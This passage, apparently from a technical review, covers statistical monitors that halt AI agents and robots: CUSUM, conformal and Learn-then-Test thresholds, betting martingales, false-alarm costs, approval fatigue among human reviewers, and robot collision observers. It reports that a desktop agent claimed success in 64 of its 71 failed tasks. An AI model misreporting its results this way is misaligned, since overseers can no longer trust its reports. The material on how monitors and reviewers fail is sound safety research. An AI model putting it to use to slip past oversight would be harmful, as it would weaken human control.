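The delay falls quickly as the fault differs more from normal behaviour, and the advantage of accumulation shrinks too. Making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. Raising γ from 1,000 to 10,000 steps between false alarms adds about five observations to the delay for a shift of one spread, and about half an observation for a shift of three.

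The formula assumes that observations are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the fault and another after it, and that false alarms are very rare. Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal by Lorden's criterion for any γ, and that Tze Leung Lai extended the lower bound in 1998 to some kinds of dependent observations.

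The need to know the fault's distribution is a problem for the mismatch rule, because much of its appeal is that nobody has to list the faults in advance. Lorden partly solved this problem for faults of unknown size, though the designer still has to know what form the change will take. The detector calculates the sum for every possible size above a minimum and uses the largest result. This takes more computation, but for a broad family of distributions the delay is close to the best possible, whatever the fault's size.

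Real detectors can fall far short of the optimum. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how quickly a monitor can detect that a language model has started to make things up. The test used 2,700 generated texts and 33 signals for each token (a word or part of one). Itkin estimated D at about 3.5, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, the smallest possible delay is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector, a neural network combined with CUSUM, took an average of 11.5 tokens in the 24% of cases it detected.

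Most of the improvement over simpler detectors came from better scores. A linear model with a threshold on each token took 30.8 tokens. Replacing it with a nonlinear model reduced this by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM reduced it by another 4.5. A CUSUM that wrongly assumed all 33 signals were normally distributed took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear model took without accumulation. These signals describe text and are not forecasts of an agent's observations, but a designer with a poor surprise score should probably still improve the score before refining how it accumulates.

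### A threshold from sound runs

An average time between false alarms is an awkward target for an agent that works in separate runs, because its operator wants to know what share of sound runs will be stopped. These two measures are easy to confuse. Itkin's texts are about 120 tokens long, so a 1% false-alarm rate per text requires a rate of about 0.01% per token.

Conformal prediction sets a threshold for whole runs and needs only recordings of failure-free ones. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, use it for two-armed robots that handle cables. They take failure-free runs held out of training, smooth the scores within each run, and keep only the highest score from each. The monitor halts a run if any smoothed score passes the threshold, so only the highest score matters.

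Suppose a designer has 99 sound runs and tolerates a 10% false-alarm rate. The designer sorts the 99 maxima and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the next sound run happens under the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. This method works whatever the shape of the distribution, but a 5% limit requires at least 19 runs.

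Calculating a separate threshold for each step in the same way would not work, because every further step gives a sound run another chance to cross a threshold. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated video as it streams, makes this point and also uses the running maximum. The runs should be of similar length too, because a long run has more chances to score high. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) trimmed their videos to equal length before calibration in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*.

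The 10% limit is an average over all the sets of runs the designer might have recorded. If the 99 runs were unusually smooth, the threshold is too low, and the robot will stop more than 10% of its sound runs as long as it uses that threshold.

### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test limits the risk that an unlucky calibration set yields a threshold with too many false alarms. The designer chooses a tolerated false-alarm rate α and a tolerated probability δ that the threshold's actual rate exceeds α. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its monitor combines six signals into a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5. The signals include the error in forecasting the next screen, the amount of text the agent writes, and how often it talks about changing its approach.

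The method has four steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds, from the highest to the lowest.
2. Count how many held-out sound runs the first candidate would halt.
3. Use a binomial test to check whether a count that low would be improbable if the true false-alarm rate were above α.
4. If it would be, move to the next candidate. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

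With 100 sound runs, a 10% limit and a δ of 5%, a threshold passes only if it halts at most four of the runs. If the true halt rate were 10%, four or fewer halts would have a probability of 2.4%, but five or fewer would have a probability of 5.8%, which exceeds δ. A conformal threshold from the same 100 runs would halt nine of them, but it would give less confidence that the true rate is within the limit.

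The fixed order matters because a designer who tried many thresholds and kept the best result could easily pick one that passed by luck. Lower thresholds always halt more runs, so the acceptable thresholds come first in the list, followed by the unacceptable ones. The method can end on an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one passes its test, which happens with a probability of at most δ. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the chosen threshold halts no more than 10% of sound runs. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 200 random splits of their data, the false-alarm rate on new runs exceeded the 10% limit in 4.5% of the repeats.

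### Betting against normal behaviour

A betting martingale lets the monitor check its evidence after every step, however long the run. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's capital in a fair game. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the evidence as the capital of someone who starts with 1 and bets that the data are not normal.

At each step, the monitor calculates a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far, including those from calibration, that are at least as high as the newest one. In normal operation, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The monitor multiplies its capital by a betting function that averages 1 over this range and pays more for small p-values. One such function is

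```
f(p) = 1 / (2√p)
```

A p-value of 0.25 leaves the capital unchanged, 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5, and 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. Three surprising steps with p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04 would raise the capital from 1 to 2.5, then 12.5, then 31.25.

The monitor halts the agent when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit. In normal operation, the probability that the capital ever reaches this threshold is at most α. This bound is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, and it holds because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. Suppose many gamblers start with 1 and each stops on reaching 20. If more than 5% of them reached 20, their capital alone would bring the average above 1, which a fair game does not allow.

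Because the limit covers every step at once, the operator does not have to decide in advance how long the run will last or how often to check. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary p-value test, which requires a sample size fixed beforehand. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) points out that 1/α can be a crude threshold, and that a designer who gives up some flexibility by committing to a maximum number of steps can use a lower one. This would suit agents with a step limit.

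Capital tends to shrink while nothing is wrong, which is a bigger problem because it delays the halt. With the betting function above, capital typically falls to about 0.00006 after 50 sound steps. If a fault then produces a p-value of 0.01 at every step, the capital takes eight steps to reach 20, compared with two if the fault had begun at the start of the run.

CUSUM has no such problem, because it works as though a new test started at every step. Lorden proved that if each of these tests has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, the average time between false alarms is at least 1/α. The restarts therefore replace a limit on the probability of any false alarm during the whole run with a minimum average time between false alarms. Raising an alarm when any test's capital reaches 20 guarantees an average of only 20 steps, so a designer who wants to guarantee an average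 of 1,000 steps has to set the threshold at 1,000.

### No guarantee of detection

Conformal thresholds, Learn-then-Test and betting martingales all limit false alarms, but none of them guarantees that the monitor will detect a fault. They are calibrated on fault-free runs, which contain no information about faults. For example, a monitor that halted one run in twenty at random would satisfy a 5% limit on false alarms.

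Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their results show how much it matters. With a certified limit of 10%, their alarm detected 42% of the agent's failures. Tightening the limit to 5% raised the CUSUM threshold from about 17 to 43 and reduced detection to 28%. They also tried a betting martingale, which stayed within its 10% limit and raised alarms earlier but detected fewer failures.

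### When the guarantees fail

The guarantees assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Normal runs recorded under the same conditions may be exchangeable, but steps within a run usually are not, because one rough patch of floor can cause errors in several forecasts in a row.

Dependence between steps can quickly push a betting martingale's false alarm rate over its limit. Suppose that scores come in blocks of four identical values, so that the same evidence is counted four times. With the betting function above, a p-value below about 0.056 is then enough to take the capital past 20 within the first block. About 5.6% of sound runs would therefore stop in their first four steps, which already exceeds the 5% limit, and every later block would add more false alarms.

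Keeping one maximum per run avoids this problem. Ward and colleagues explain that this requires the runs to be exchangeable, but not the steps within them. The same reasoning applies to Learn-then-Test when it counts halted runs, as Kumar and colleagues do.

Dependence also makes the delay formula unreliable. In Itkin's data, the scores of neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. The actual delay was 11.5 tokens, but the version of the formula for independent observations, adjusted for the quality of the score, predicted 5.9, and the version for dependent observations predicted about 126. A designer with strongly correlated scores should therefore measure the delay directly.

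Changing conditions are harder to handle because they can make new runs differ from the calibration runs. Ward and colleagues list changes in the environment, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as possible causes. Ho and colleagues do not assume that their threshold carries a guarantee, since they cannot be sure that calibration and test runs are exchangeable. For software agents, a model update may be enough to cause a mismatch. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planning model and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. An agent that learns while it works may also undermine its own calibration. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this for monitors whose scores come from the learning model itself.

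*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proves that if a martingale's assumption fails at some point with probability δ, the false-alarm limit rises from α to α + δ. The proof uses a copy of the capital that is frozen just before the first violation. This copy still obeys Ville's inequality, and it differs from the real capital only in runs where a violation occurs. A 2% risk of violation, for example, raises a 5% limit to 7%. Estimating δ is difficult because the calibration data contain little information about how likely conditions are to change.

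After any significant change to the agent or its surroundings, designers have to recalibrate using new runs in which the agent works properly. Until they have collected enough of these runs, they cannot know the false-alarm rate.

### Choosing by the time to harm

The choice between a single-step and a cumulative test depends on how long a fault takes to cause harm, because the detection delay plus the stopping time must be shorter than that.

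Suppose a robot arm moves at 50 cm per second, receives ten observations per second, and is 20 cm from a person. A fault could make it hit the person in 0.4 seconds. If braking takes 0.1 seconds, the monitor has three observations in which to detect the fault. With 1,000 steps between false alarms, the delay formula requires D to be at least 6.9 / 3, or 2.3, which corresponds to a shift of about 2.1 times the normal spread. Even the best detector would typically be too late for smaller faults, and for larger ones a single-step threshold is almost as fast as CUSUM. To protect the person from smaller faults, the designer would have to slow the arm, improve the forecast or accept more false alarms.

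The test can be much more sensitive when a fault develops slowly. If a cooling system takes 200 observations to overheat after its pump weakens, the same calculation gives a shift of about a quarter of the normal spread. A single-step threshold would probably miss a change that small, so a cumulative test is the better choice. These figures are based on average delays under the formula's assumptions, so a careful designer would leave a margin for faults that take longer to detect.

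For a software agent, the harm may depend more on the type of action than on elapsed time. Reading the wrong file ten times may do no damage, but one wrong payment can be impossible to reverse. A cumulative alarm suits long stretches of reversible work, and Kumar and colleagues found theirs most useful on long, unproductive runs. A single-step threshold is better before an action the agent cannot undo, because the monitor may not get a second observation.

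Many agents face both kinds of fault, so a designer can run both tests and halt the agent when either raises an alarm. With the delivery robot's settings, a single error of 3.5 cm is enough to raise CUSUM from zero to its alarm threshold. Adding the single-step threshold of 2 cm would also stop the robot for isolated errors between 2 and 3.5 cm. To keep total false alarms within 5% of sound runs, the designer could allow 1% for the single-step test and 4% for CUSUM. The larger share should go to the test that guards against the more harmful fault.

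## False alarms: how often they occur and what they cost

A false-alarm rate that looks negligible for one step can stop most of an agent's sound runs. If every step has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a 1,000-step run has a chance of 0.999^1000, or about 37%, of finishing without one. The mismatch rule would halt the other 63% of sound runs. To halt only 5% of them, the per-step rate p has to satisfy

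```
(1 − p)^1000 = 0.95
```

This gives a p of about 0.005%, or one false alarm in roughly 20,000 steps. The tolerable rate shrinks in proportion to the length of the run:

| Length of run | Sound runs halted at 0.1% per step | Per-step rate that halts 5% of sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 2% | 0.26% |
| 100 steps | 10% | 0.051% |
| 1,000 steps | 63% | 0.0051% |
| 10,000 steps | over 99.9% | 0.00051% |

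Dependence between steps usually reduces the share of sound runs that halt. False alarms tend to cluster, because whatever makes one forecast fail often makes the next few fail too. Suppose 0.1% of steps raise false alarms, but the alarms come in bursts of ten. A 1,000-step run then contains an average of 0.1 bursts, rather than one isolated alarm, and only about 10% of sound runs halt. In principle, a per-step rate of 0.1% could halt anywhere from 0.1% of sound runs, if those runs have an alarm at every step, to 100%, if every run has exactly one.

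Designers therefore have to count halted runs. If none of 59 sound runs is halted, a designer can be 95% confident that the true share of sound runs halted is below 5%, even if the steps within each run depend on one another. *E-valuator* (2025) shows how to convert a limit that holds only with a stated confidence, such as one from Learn-then-Test, into a limit on the overall chance of a false alarm. If the designer is 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 10%, the overall chance of halting a new sound run is at most 10% + 5% = 15%.

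Some monitors have a more harmful kind of dependence, in which one false alarm causes others. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that help maintain machinery. The monitor leaves rejected sensor data out of the history it uses for later checks, so one rejection can lead to more. When thresholds were set separately for each window of data, the monitor falsely rejected 9.8% of windows on average on engines that ran until they failed, compared with a target of 5%. Calibrating over whole histories brought the rate below 5%. An agent that halts at its first alarm avoids this problem, unless an operator dismisses the alarm and lets the agent continue with a gap in its record.

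### CURA's alarms on 361 desktop tasks

The most detailed measurements for a software agent come from CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues described in August 2026. They ran an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, with a limit of 100 steps per task. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. It claimed success in 64 of the failures and never declared that it had failed.

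CURA's CUSUM, with thresholds from Learn-then-Test, adds up six signals on a common scale:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "try again"
- how far the step's duration, screen change and amount of text differ from those of successful steps of the same type
- the error in a forecast of the next screen
- the number of tokens the agent writes
- how widely the agent's visits are spread over different screens
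- how new the screens are, with fewer new screens counting as a higher risk

Only the screen forecast resembles the mismatch rule, but its predictor lacks an essential input, the agent's action. It forecasts the screen that usually comes next in a successful run, so it cannot directly distinguish a click on "Save" from a click on "Delete". CURA is good evidence about how often a run-level alarm misfires, but weak evidence about forecasts of an action's effects.

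| False-alarm limit | CUSUM threshold | Sound runs flagged | Failures caught | Median steps from alarm to end of failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

At the 10% limit, CURA caught 30 of the 71 failures and flagged 19 of the 290 sound runs in the same data that set the threshold. In the 200 random splits, it flagged an average of 5.6% of new sound runs and caught 41% of failures.

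The limit applies to the whole mix of tasks, so the false-alarm rate on one kind of task can exceed it. On tasks that involved several applications, CURA flagged 10.8% of sound runs but caught 61% of failures. On word-processing tasks, it flagged 2 of 20 sound runs and caught none of the three failures, so an operator who used the agent just for documents would have seen only false alarms.

### What the screen forecast added

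Kumar and colleagues scored completed runs and measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. Scores based only on the number of steps and tokens reached 0.794. Adding the agent's phrases and how unusual its steps were raised this to 0.803, and adding the screen forecast raised it to 0.828. Only the last increase, of 0.025, was statistically significant (p = 0.043).

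This gain is small and may not be robust. Under a stricter procedure, which refitted the models and chose the signals again for each part of the data, the full combination scored 0.802. On a weaker agent with 7 billion parameters, adding the screen forecast lowered the AUROC to 0.768, below the 0.784 for length alone. The tests also used completed runs, so they do not measure how many more failures the forecast helped to catch in time.

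Counting tokens is a strong rival to the whole monitor, because failing runs tend to be long. The total number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.802 by itself, and CURA's advantage of 0.026 over it was not statistically significant (p = 0.101). CURA did better as a live alarm. The table shows how many of the 71 failures each alarm caught after the same calibration:

| False-alarm limit | CURA | Token count with CUSUM | Step count |
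|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 13 |
| 10% | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| 20% | 43 | 27 | 33 |

At the 10% limit, the step-count alarm goes off at step 40. Six signals, including a neural network that encodes every screenshot, detected six more failures than the step-count alarm did.

Some of CURA's success may also come from recognising hard tasks. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and scores every attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.9 across all 20 attempts, but it cannot tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Among attempts at the same task, monitors that judged a run early had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55,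 while stopping runs early needed an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to save enough computation to be worthwhile. CURA's main results rest on one attempt per task, so they cannot show whether it detected runs that were going wrong or just hard tasks.

### Few alarms are correct when failures are rare

An operator who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That depends on the share of runs that fail, p, as well as on the share of failures caught, c, and the share of sound runs flagged, f:

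```
share of alarms that are correct = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)
```

In CURA's test, about a fifth of the runs failed. At the 10% limit, there were 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about three alarms in five were correct.

If a more reliable agent fails in one run out of 100, then 100 of 10,000 runs fail. A monitor that performs as before catches about 42 of those failures and also flags about 650 of the 9,900 successful runs, so only about 6% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, it would have to flag no more than 0.43% of successful runs while still catching 42% of failures. CURA's detection had already fallen to 28% at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%.

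The same arithmetic makes a monitor look better than it is when the agent usually fails. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, tested a monitor on a coding agent, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of the agent's runs failed, so flagging every run would have been almost as accurate. The monitor caught 95.5% of failures, which implies that it also flagged about 84% of the successful runs. A monitor's precision on an unreliable agent is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on a reliable one.

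### The cost of stopping

Kumar and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every alarm had ended the run. With a threshold that flagged 10% of sound runs, the share of tasks fully solved fell from 80.3% to 72.3%, a loss of 29 tasks, but the agent used 28.3% fewer tokens and 27.0% fewer steps. A threshold that flagged 2% of sound runs had a better balance, saving 17.7% of tokens while lowering the share of tasks solved by 1.6 percentage points.

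An outright stop can only lower the success rate, because it ends failing runs without repairing them. According to *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), an intervention that rescues a share r of failing runs and spoils a share d of successful ones raises the success rate only when the agent's failure rate is above d/(r + d). An outright stop rescues no runs, so r is 0 and the failure rate would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible.

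Even milder interventions can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. When a critic model predicted failure, Vasudev and colleagues either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. Although the critic's AUROC was 0.94, one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for an agent that failed about 94% of its tasks in a simulated household.

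Some monitors do worse than stopping at random. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a monitor withheld an agent's answer when it detected a problem. The agent gave 144 correct answers without the monitor and 41 with it. The monitor intervened on 186 tasks, of which the unmonitored agent had got 100 wrong. Because the agent was wrong 70% of the time, 186 tasks chosen at random would be expected to include about 130 wrong answers. Part of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

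The case for halting therefore has to rest on the time or harm it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated the time for simulated robot arms that reset and try again after an alarm. A correct alarm saves the remaining steps of a doomed attempt, while a false one wastes a reset and a good attempt. The two balance at a false-alarm rate of

```
f* = p/(1 − p) × (share of failures caught × cost of steps saved) / (cost of a false alarm)
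```

In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed. A monitor for lack of progress caught 88% of these failures, on average 87 steps before the time limit. If a reset counts as 1 unit of loss and a typical successful attempt as 0.1, each caught failure saves 0.09 units and each false alarm loses 1.24. The break-even false-alarm rate is 0.159 × (0.88 × 0.09) / 1.24, or about 1%, where 0.159 is the ratio of failed to successful attempts. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would have broken even at a rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% across the two robot policies tested.

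These limits are strict because every failure in the simulation was a harmless timeout. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and halting prevented it, the same formula would allow a false-alarm rate of about 11%. Far more false alarms would be acceptable for a robot that could injure someone than for one that might waste a minute.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens to the halted run. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a stronger model correct the agent when CURA's alarm went off at the 20% limit. Of the 46 successful runs that the alarm had flagged, 38 succeeded again when rerun this way, whereas stopping them outright would have lost all 46. The reruns also turned 23 of 70 failures into successes, and full solves rose to 84.5%, though some of those 23 tasks might have succeeded on any second attempt.

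### Thresholds that do not transfer

A false-alarm rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. CURA's rate tripled when Kumar and colleagues upgraded the agent's planner, and its AUROC fell to 0.717. They seem to have run the stronger planner on tasks that the original agent had failed, so harder tasks may explain part of the increase.

Upgrading an agent can reduce the share of alarms that are correct, both because the monitor may flag more sound runs and because a better agent fails less often. Suppose an upgrade cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10% but raises the share of sound runs flagged from 6.6% to about 20%. If the monitor still catches 42% of failures, the share of correct alarms falls from about three in five to one in five.

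False-alarm rates can drift even if the agent stays the same. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set all their thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data. On new data, the progress monitor's rate was about 7% for both robot policies, and a monitor that used one policy's internal representations averaged 26.5%. *ConfGuard* calibrated thresholds under smooth operating conditions, then tested them where conditions switched abruptly. The average rate stayed at 4.0%, below the 5% target, but one repetition reached 6.1%, and the method's guarantee did not cover the change in conditions.

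### Harmless causes of surprise

Many forecasts fail for reasons unrelated to danger. Rabanser and colleagues list several that software agents meet in ordinary use. A service may time out or send a malformed reply. It may return the right information with its fields reordered or its dates in a different format, or an update may rename a parameter. If the world model forecasts a reply word for word, each of these produces a high surprise score even when the action worked.

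Other people and programs can also make a forecast fail. Suppose an agent forecasts that a shared folder will contain 40 files after it adds one, but a colleague saves two more in the meantime. The agent finds 42 files, so its forecast fails although nothing has gone wrong. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) studies this problem by pairing changes that make an agent's planned action wrong with changes that do not. It also cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded agent runs but raised alarms on 29.3% of the harmless ones.

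A language-model agent may take a different route each time it attempts the same task, and an unusual but valid route can cause a false alarm by leading to screens that the forecaster has rarely seen. Designers can prevent some false alarms by comparing the meaning of replies instead of their wording, but telling harmful changes from harmless ones in general is much harder.

### How people respond to frequent alarms

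If a person must clear each halt, false alarms also affect how carefully that person checks the real ones. Hospitals have long experience with this problem. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that as many as 85% to 99% of alarms in intensive care are false or clinically insignificant, and that nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, a study in a children's hospital, notes that in psychology experiments people quickly learn to ignore frequent false alarms or respond to them more slowly.

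Training helps only a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded ineffectively to 61.1% of alarms before using a manual on alarm management and to 53.1% afterwards. An ineffective response meant silencing, ignoring or switching off the alarm without investigating, or responding late.

The closest evidence for software agents concerns requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had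 less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also making the case for an automatic check that would replace most requests. But the decline over a session fits the hospital evidence.

People also turn the interruptions off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and that users approve 97% of permission requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

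Sending more decisions to a tired reviewer could make an agent less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then became steadily less reliable. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review. The result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, and Turan did not test it on people.

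If the operator ignores an automatic halt, the agent stays stopped, which is an advantage over a permission request that people approve by habit. But the operator may restart the agent without investigating, or raise the threshold until the monitor no longer halts it. Suppose an operator supervises 200 runs a day, 1% of them fail, and the monitor has CURA's rates at the 10% limit. The operator would have to clear about 13 false halts a day and would see a correct one slightly less than once a day. If the operator recognised real faults only as often as Anthropic's testers did, the system would end up stopping about 6% of failures instead of 42%.

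Operators may review halts more carefully if they are rare and well explained. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they review substantial questions more carefully. A designer could therefore base the false-alarm rate on the number of halts that someone can properly investigate. If operators can handle two false halts a day among 200 runs of 1,000 steps each, the monitor can halt about 1% of sound runs. If the steps are independent, that allows about one false alarm per 100,000 steps.

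## Fault detection in robots

Robot arms have used failed predictions to detect collisions for about two decades. An arm that works beside people has to react when it hits someone, and engineers prefer to detect this without covering the arm in touch sensors. They use a physical model to calculate how the arm should move under the torque (turning force) of its motors, and treat any difference from the actual movement as a sign of contact. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) reviews these methods and reports their use in commercial arms such as the KUKA iiwa and ABB's YuMi.

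### The momentum observer

Haddadin and colleagues recommend tracking the arm's generalized momentum, p = M(q)q̇, where q is the list of joint positions and q̇ is the list of joint velocities. M(q) is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard the arm is to accelerate in its current posture. If nothing touches the arm, its momentum changes at the rate τ − β, where τ is the motor torque and β combines gravity with the effects of the arm's own motion. A collision adds an external torque, τₑₓₜ, to this rate.

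The momentum observer calculates a residual r for each joint:

```
r(t) = K × [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ − β + r) ds ],   integrated from 0 to t
```

The integral is the forecast change in momentum, and K is a gain that the engineer chooses. The forecast includes r itself, so the observer treats the residual as the missing torque and its forecast gradually catches up with the arm. Since the actual momentum changes at the rate τ − β + τₑₓₜ, differentiating the formula gives

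```
dr/dt = K × (τₑₓₜ − r)
```

The residual therefore moves towards the outside torque, faster the further away it is. If a constant torque τₑₓₜ begins at time 0, the residual at time t is τₑₓₜ(1 − e^(−Kt)), which reaches 63% of the torque after 1/K seconds. In one simulation, Haddadin and colleagues used a gain K of 15 per second and applied 10 newton-metres (Nm) to a joint for 70 milliseconds. The formula gives a residual of about 6.5 Nm at the end of the push. A higher gain shortens the lag but lets more sensor noise through.

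Tracking momentum doesn't require the arm's acceleration. Most arms measure only position, so calculating acceleration means differentiating position twice, which greatly amplifies noise. An observer that tracks the arm's total energy is even simpler, but it can miss a sharp blow to a stationary arm and any force at right angles to the movement.

### From contact to stop

The residual is never exactly zero because of friction, sensor noise and errors in the physical model. Haddadin and colleagues therefore set each joint's threshold slightly above the largest residual recorded during movements without contact. This method resembles the conformal thresholds for whole runs but has no stated false-alarm rate. With 99 comparable recordings, the chance of a false alarm at a given joint would be at most 1%.

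Published settings give an idea of the delay. De Luca, in *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, a set of course slides, describes a two-link test rig that takes a reading every millisecond and uses a gain of 50 per second. In one experiment, the residual had to stay above the threshold for 20 milliseconds before the monitor declared a fault. Suppose an arm with these settings has a threshold of 2 Nm, moves at 50 cm per second, and hits something that pushes back with a steady 10 Nm. If the brakes need 100 milliseconds, the collision unfolds like this:

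| Time after contact | Residual | Distance moved since contact | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 Nm | 0 cm | Contact |
| 4.5 ms | 2.0 Nm | 0.2 cm | Residual passes the threshold |
| 24.5 ms | 7.1 Nm | 1.2 cm | Alarm, and the brakes engage |
| 124.5 ms | – | 3.7 cm | Arm stops |

Most of the stopping distance comes from braking, so a faster detector would help only a little. Softer contacts take longer to detect. A steady torque of 2.5 Nm takes 32 milliseconds to push the residual past the threshold, and a torque below 2 Nm never does.

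The 20-millisecond wait can also make the monitor miss brief collisions. If the 10 Nm push lasted only 5 milliseconds, the residual would stay above the threshold for less than 3 milliseconds, so the monitor would miss it. De Luca used the wait to detect a motor that had lost 10% of its power, which is a persistent fault. To detect collisions, an engineer would need a shorter wait and would have to accept more false alarms or reduce the noise another way.

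Filtering slow changes out of the residual allows a lower threshold for detecting hard impacts. This works because an impact changes the residual quickly, while errors in the physical model usually change slowly as the arm moves. However, the filtered residual misses a slow push, such as an arm gradually pressing someone against a wall. Haddadin and colleagues suggest running the filtered and unfiltered versions in parallel.

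### Finding the part that failed

Fault isolation means working out which part has failed. It requires a set of residuals that each respond to some faults and not others, so that the pattern of responses identifies the fault. The momentum observer provides such a set because a fault in one motor affects only that joint's residual. A collision generally affects the residuals of the joint that moves the struck link and every joint between it and the base, but none further out. For example, a blow to the forearm can put torque on the elbow and shoulder, but not on the wrist.

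For an arm with three joints, numbered from the base, the patterns are:

| Event | Joint 1 residual | Joint 2 residual | Joint 3 residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor 1 fails | responds | zero | zero |
| Motor 2 fails | zero | responds | zero |
| Motor 3 fails | zero | zero | responds |
| Collision with link 1 | responds | zero | zero |
| Collision with link 2 | responds | responds | zero |
| Collision with link 3 | responds | responds | responds |

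Residuals can expose faults that are hard to see in a robot's movement. In a simulation by De Luca, both motors of a two-joint arm lost all their torque for several seconds, at partly overlapping times. The faults were not clearly visible in the joint positions, but the residuals reproduced each motor's missing torque. In a second simulation, De Luca added noise to one motor's signal, and the other joint's residual was unaffected.

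The table shows that the failure of motor 1 and a collision with link 1 produce the same pattern, so the residuals alone cannot distinguish them. For an arm with n joints, the residuals can separate at most n faults if the faults may happen at the same time. A two-joint arm with a force sensor has four possible faults, one for each motor and one for each of the sensor's two readings. De Luca's method can identify all four only by assuming that they never occur together.

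Finding the exact point of contact can be harder still. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a robot leg with two joints that moves in a plane. A contact has three unknowns (its position and the two components of its force), but the leg has only two torque readings, so many different contacts would produce the same readings.

The right response depends on isolation because stopping, the simplest reaction, is sometimes wrong. Haddadin and colleagues warn that a stopped robot may block or constrain the person it has hit. If the forearm has pinned someone's hand to a table, locking the joints keeps the hand pinned. The arm should back away, which requires knowing where the force acts and in what direction. If the cause is a failed motor, though, the arm may be unable to back away without it.

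### Learned forecasts for cables, gauges and cranes

Researchers have trained world models for tasks that a model of the arm's momentum does not fully cover, such as handling cables, because no simple equation predicts what a camera will show when a gripper fumbles a cable. Three studies from 2026 tested these world models on real robots.

Ward and colleagues studied a two-armed robot that plugs in cables at a data centre, steered by a technician over 7,000 miles away. They used 83 successful runs to train and validate a world model that forecasts the next gripper camera views and joint readings. A pretrained network compresses the images first, so the model needed fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters. They tested two scores, the forecast error and the model's uncertainty about its forecast, and compared them with several alternatives. They set the threshold with the aim of flagging 15%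 of successful runs.

| Score | Failures caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
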